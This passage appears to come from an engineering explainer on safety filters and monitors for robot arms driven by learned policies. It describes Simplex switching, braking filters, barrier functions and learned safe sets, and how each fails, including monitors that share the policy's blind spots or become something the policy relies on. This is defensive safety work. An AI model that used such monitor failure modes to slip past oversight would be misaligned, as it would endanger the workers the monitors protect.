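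With separation monitoring alone, the arm can't place a bracket in the worker's palm. It has to either stop half a metre short and wait at a monitored standstill while the worker reaches for the bracket, or rely on force limiting for the last stretch.

The formula also assumes that the arm brakes as well as expected. The 2025 edition adds functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. According to Hartmann and colleagues, makers of robots without these functions have to measure stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and reach.

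Force limiting allows contact but keeps it below the level that causes injury. IBF Solutions distinguishes a body part that is clamped and can't escape from one that the robot only pushes aside. The standard gives force and pressure limits for both cases, covering 29 regions of the body. Pressure matters because a 50-newton push exerts 50 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of one square centimetre, but 500 through a bracket edge 1 millimetre thick and 1 centimetre long.

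The company that sets up the workbench must measure these forces and pressures. With a fixed program, it can measure them where the path brings the arm close to a person. Under a learned policy, the arm might touch the worker anywhere it can reach, so the measurements would have to cover the worst posture and speed that the other limits allow.

The standard makes an exception for small robots. An arm that weighs no more than 10 kilograms, pushes with no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 0.25 metres a second belongs to Class I, and its safety functions need only PL b instead of PL d. This could mislead a buyer, because the class describes only the arm and does not change if the arm holds a scalpel.

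Some wrong commands satisfy every function in the table. The policy could tip a mug so that hot tea runs across the bench into the worker's lap, or open the gripper above someone's foot while the arm stands still. These hazards belong to part 2 of the standard, which covers the whole application, including the workpiece. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* gives welding and laser cutting as examples of hazards that part 1 leaves to part 2. The remedies are mostly physical and work whatever the policy commands, such as a lid on the mug, rounded edges on the bracket, a sheath over the blade, or a gripper that keeps its grip when it loses power.

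### The safety bag and Simplex

Engineers supervised untrusted software in this way long before learned policies. The catalogue of techniques in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of IEC 61508 describes a "safety bag", a monitor that runs on an independent computer and only has to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer approaches a hazardous state, one of the two computers must bring the system back to a safe state. The catalogue cites a 1988 conference paper on using AI to improve software safety.

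The safety bag must also follow a different specification from the main computer. For a learned policy, the nearest thing to a specification is its training data, so a second network trained on the same recordings of bare hands would not meet this requirement. A rule such as "no faster than 0.25 metres a second within a metre of any object that moves" applies equally to bare and gloved hands because it doesn't mention hands.

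A safety bag needs a safety rating suited to the risk, and getting that rating is practical because the bag can be simple. A rated speed monitor is about the simplest example.

The Simplex architecture adds a second controller that can take over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe its three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The module has to switch while the baseline controller can still prevent harm. If that controller simply brakes, the condition is:

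speed² / (2 × deceleration) < distance to the obstacle

An arm moving at 0.5 metres a second that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 5 centimetres to stop. Suppose a worker's hand is on the bench 7 centimetres away, and the policy's next action would move the arm 2.5 centimetres closer at the same speed. That would leave only 4.5 centimetres, so the module has to reject the action and brake now, even though the arm is not yet in danger of hitting anything.

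In the original design, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. Phan and colleagues' design returns control to the neural network when a simulation predicts no new switch within a set number of steps, or when the system is well away from the switching boundary. The condition for switching back is stricter than the one for switching to the baseline, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

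They also found a reason not to train a policy behind such a filter. In one experiment, networks learned to control an inverted pendulum while the baseline controller replaced every unrecoverable action, meaning one after which it could no longer guarantee safety. In tests from 1,000 starting states, these networks produced an unrecoverable action in every run, while networks penalized for such actions produced none. A policy that looks safe with its filter on may therefore depend on the filter constantly, so engineers should record how often the filter replaces an action.

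### Braking along the policy's own path

For a robot arm, the baseline controller can be a braking movement, but the choice of path matters. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, argue that a filter should slow the arm without pushing it off the path the policy chose. A detour leads to positions and camera views that were not in the training data, where learned policies are especially unreliable. Their filter, PACS, works as follows:

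1. It turns the action chunk into a smooth, timed path that respects the joint limits.
2. It takes the next short piece of that path and adds a braking movement that ends at a standstill on the path.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during this time and all the space the person could reach.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the piece. If they do, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

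Step 3 is called reachability analysis. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, a hand can move at up to 1.6 metres a second, and its measured position may be off by 2 centimetres, then the hand could be anywhere within 34 centimetres of that measured position by the time the arm stops. The guarantee holds for each piece of the path because the arm starts in a safe state and never begins a new piece without a checked way to stop.

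A handover needs contact, so PACS can also permit an overlap if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The speeds in this table assume that the moving part of the arm acts like a mass of 3 kilograms:

| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 3 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper against a hand that can move away | 0.265 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Gripper against a clamped hand | 0.014 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Fork near the eye | 0.001 J | 0.03 m/s |

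At the common speed limit of 0.25 metres a second, the same mass carries 0.094 joules, almost seven times the energy limit for a clamped hand. A general speed limit is therefore a poor substitute for one set for the type of contact. But the filter has to use the limit that matches the actual contact. If the robot picks up a screwdriver instead of a bracket and the filter still uses the limit for a blunt gripper, it will enforce a limit that doesn't apply to the screwdriver.

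Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a Franka arm in three tasks: sorting blocks next to a person, taking blocks from a hand, and feeding. They ran each combination of task and policy 30 times. The average success rate was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. They recorded no violations of the safety rule with the filter. Without it, the arm broke the rule at 56% of time steps and at least once in every run.

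A violation here means that the calculation could not rule out harmful contact, not that the arm hurt anyone, and the counted feeding runs used a printed face. The filter enforces the same rule that the count measures, so zero violations show that the filter worked in real time. They don't test its assumptions that sensors locate the person within a known error, that nobody moves faster than the assumed maximum, and that the arm follows its commands closely.

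The policy in these experiments receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slower arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs. Planning the whole chunk together also helps. In simulation, PACS succeeded in 69% to 72% of runs, depending on the safety rule, compared with 41% to 44% for a version that planned each action separately.

PACS is less useful against a fixed obstacle. If the policy plans a path through a toolbox on the bench, braking along that path leaves the arm stuck in front of the toolbox. Römer and colleagues leave fixed and nearly fixed obstacles to future work.

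### Steering away with barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter steer around an obstacle. It assigns each state of the robot a number h, which is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Suppose h is the distance to the worker's hand, the hand is still, and α is 2 per second. At 20 centimetres the arm may approach at up to 40 centimetres a second, at 5 centimetres at up to 10, and at zero not at all. Moving sideways doesn't reduce the distance, so the rule doesn't limit it. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's original command.

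Parma and colleagues used this method for separation monitoring. Their h is the smallest distance they expect between the person and the arm during an emergency stop, minus a reserve of 0.25 metres. They estimate the person's acceleration as well as speed, so they don't have to assume that everyone nearby is rushing towards the arm.

In simulations of 15,000 seconds each, a robot arm with a conventional separation monitor completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task and reached every point on the path. With a barrier filter that could steer it freely, the arm completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points, and its detours took it into the operator's workspace. With a third version that could slow the arm or steer it, but only within a narrow tube around the path, the arm completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points.

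Parma and colleagues conclude that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but in their own test on a real arm, h was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. This happened because the person had moved faster than the estimate predicted and the arm could not reverse at once. They suggest a larger reserve, which would reduce the method's productivity gain.

The controller is also a Python program on a desktop processor. It failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of its two-millisecond cycles, or about seven times an hour, and repeated its previous command each time. One repeated command is probably harmless. But a program like this follows the distance rules of ISO 10218 without being a rated safety function, so it still needs a rated monitor as a backup.

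In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) extended barrier functions to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors, then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth h that is zero on every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. It checks h at hundreds of points on the arm and adds points around the held object when the gripper closes. Each update takes 8.5 milliseconds with a fine grid around the task and a coarse grid elsewhere, compared with 262 milliseconds with a fine grid everywhere.

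They tested VLPSA with the policy π0.5 in 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles:

| Filter | Runs without a collision | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 49% | 18% |
| VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper | 73% | 68% | 54% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 77% | 52% | 38% |
| VLPSA | 91% | 56% | 52% |

When the filter left out the held object, the share of runs with a collision rose from 9% to 23%. Such a filter protects a worker at the bench from the arm but not from the bracket the arm is holding.

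The guarantee is conditional, so 9% of runs still ended in a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues name three causes: obstacles that the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a simulator effect that disturbed the arm's tracking. They also demonstrated the filter on a real Franka arm, where it guided a banana through clutter and past a person who kept interfering, but they did not report a success rate.

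Römer and colleagues got far worse results with barrier functions. In their simulations, a barrier filter cut the success rate to 4%, compared with 70% when the policy ran through the same system with no safety stops. In the real sorting task, the barrier filter succeeded in 43% of runs and PACS in 80%. These results don't necessarily conflict with VLPSA's. VLPSA's simulated obstacles were static, and avoiding them often saved a run that a collision would have ended. In the tests of PACS, the obstacle or person moved, and the barrier filter often pushed the arm into places from which the policy couldn't recover. A robot can brake on its path and wait for a hand to move away, but it has to steer around a toolbox. A shared bench has both kinds of obstacle, so Parma and colleagues' tube is an attractive compromise, although they tested it on planned paths and not with a learned policy.

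### When the safe set is learned

PACS and the barrier filters rely on geometry that an engineer can inspect. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, instead trained a network to recognise the situations from which a policy usually succeeds. It combines three scores: whether the target object is in view, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. The network estimates the lowest combined score for the rest of the run:

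value now = min(score now, γ × value at the next step)

The factor γ gives later moments slightly less weight. Because of the minimum, a good start can't make up for a bad grasp later. If the value is negative, TAIL-Safe adjusts the command in small steps in the direction that raises the value, and the robot halts if ten steps are not enough.

Learning where a policy fails requires many examples of failure, so Ahmed and Begum generated them in a digital copy of the workbench made from 100 photographs. They ran about 500 disturbed attempts per task, and about 40% failed. On a real arm, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts at two tasks. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task.

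The task success results are impressive, but "safe" has a narrower meaning here than in the other filters. None of the three scores involves a person, so a command to carry a well-gripped bracket past the worker's ear could receive a high value.

The assurance is also empirical, as Ahmed and Begum say. It applies to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual positions. On held-out data, the network rated 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe. The digital copy had also predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. An engineer can check the braking formula in Simplex on paper, but the learned boundary needs new tests whenever the policy, the camera or the parts change.

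### When the filter shares the policy's mistake

A filter can calculate everything correctly and still miss the worker's hand if it relies on the policy's own cameras. Suppose a reflection hides the hand from the camera above the bench, and the policy plans a path through the hand. If PACS gets its positions from the same picture, it won't detect the hand or calculate the space the hand could reach, so its proof won't account for the hand.

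Suppose the policy and the filter each overlook a hand in 1 of 1,000 handovers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hand once in a million handovers, or about once every 2,100 shifts at 480 handovers a shift. If the filter instead misses one in ten of the hands that the policy misses, both miss the same hand once in 10,000 handovers, or about once every 21 shifts. The filter's overall error rate is the same in both cases, so engineers should test it on scenes where the policy failed as well as on a random sample.

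Checking several copies of a policy against one another works poorly on such scenes. Ahmed and Begum trained five versions of a policy from different random starting points and used disagreement between them as a warning sign. This was barely better than guessing (ROC-AUC of 52.5%) because the five versions tended to choose the same wrong action. TAIL-Safe's score for unfamiliar images uses features from the policy's own visual encoder, so two scenes that produce the same features also get the same score.

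VLPSA measures obstacles with lidar as well as stereo cameras, which gives it information that a camera-based policy lacks. But the arm has to touch some objects, so an image-recognition program finds the items named in the task and the filter deletes them from its map. If that program mistakes the worker's glove for the tray, the filter deletes the hand. The filter also ignores readings very close to the arm's surface so that the arm doesn't try to avoid itself. It could therefore leave out a hand that is already resting on the arm at start-up.

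Parma and colleagues used a radar-camera sensor to confirm the operator's position. Radar complements an ordinary camera because dim light and glove colour don't affect it. But the two sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply, a clock or a bracket that gets knocked out of line, or if a toolbox blocks the view of both. Independence is a condition for claiming diagnostic coverage, and it should be checked just as carefully when no one claims coverage for the filter.

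### Choosing how to stop

Once a check trips, the robot has to do something, and the best reaction depends on what it is holding and who is nearby:

| Reaction | Suits | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Brake along the path | A person passing through | The path leads straight to the person |
| Hold position under power | A full mug or a heavy part | The arm is pressing on a trapped hand |
| Controlled stop, then power off | Most faults of the policy computer | The robot has to balance |
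| Immediate removal of power | A drive that may not obey a braking command | The load can fall |

Harder braking shortens the distance to a standstill but can create a hazard of its own. When the arm decelerates, the surface of a liquid tilts:

rise at the rim = half the mug's width × deceleration / 9.81

In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises about 1 centimetre at a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. Joint 1 of the Franka arm can produce roughly 7 metres per second squared at a reach of 0.7 metres, which raises the liquid almost 3 centimetres, and sloshing can take it higher. A designer who wants the arm to carry hot tea near people has to choose a low speed, so that gentle braking is enough to stop it.

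If a robot has trapped someone's hand, stopping keeps the hand trapped. Holding position maintains the pressure, and brakes that lock the joints may do the same. A filter such as Parma and colleagues' can move the arm away from a person, but only if the space behind the arm is free. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has a clause on moving a robot without drive power. Workers at a shared bench should practise this before they need it.

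Gravity still acts on the arm after it loses power. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires the arm to hold a safe position when the power fails, and it explicitly addresses gravity and stored energy. The gripper needs the same attention because it may drop its load when it loses power.

The reactions can also happen in sequence. A filter might slow the arm when it reaches 0.20 metres a second, while the rated monitor stops it at 0.25. Most wrong commands then delay the work by only a second or two, and the hard stop is reserved for when the filter fails. The filter may let the arm continue once the person has moved away. After a stop by the safety controller, the restart interlock in the new edition should keep the arm still until someone deliberately resets it.

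A balancing robot can't use the last two rows of the table until it is in a stable position, as Agility Robotics found with Digit, which could fall after a communication fault. The robot needs a baseline controller, in the Simplex sense, that can make it crouch or sit down from any posture the policy might leave it in. If that takes two seconds, the motors, the balance sensors and the computer running the controller have to keep working for those two seconds, despite the fault that made the stop necessary. People also have to stay out of the area where the robot could fall, because the controller may not succeed.
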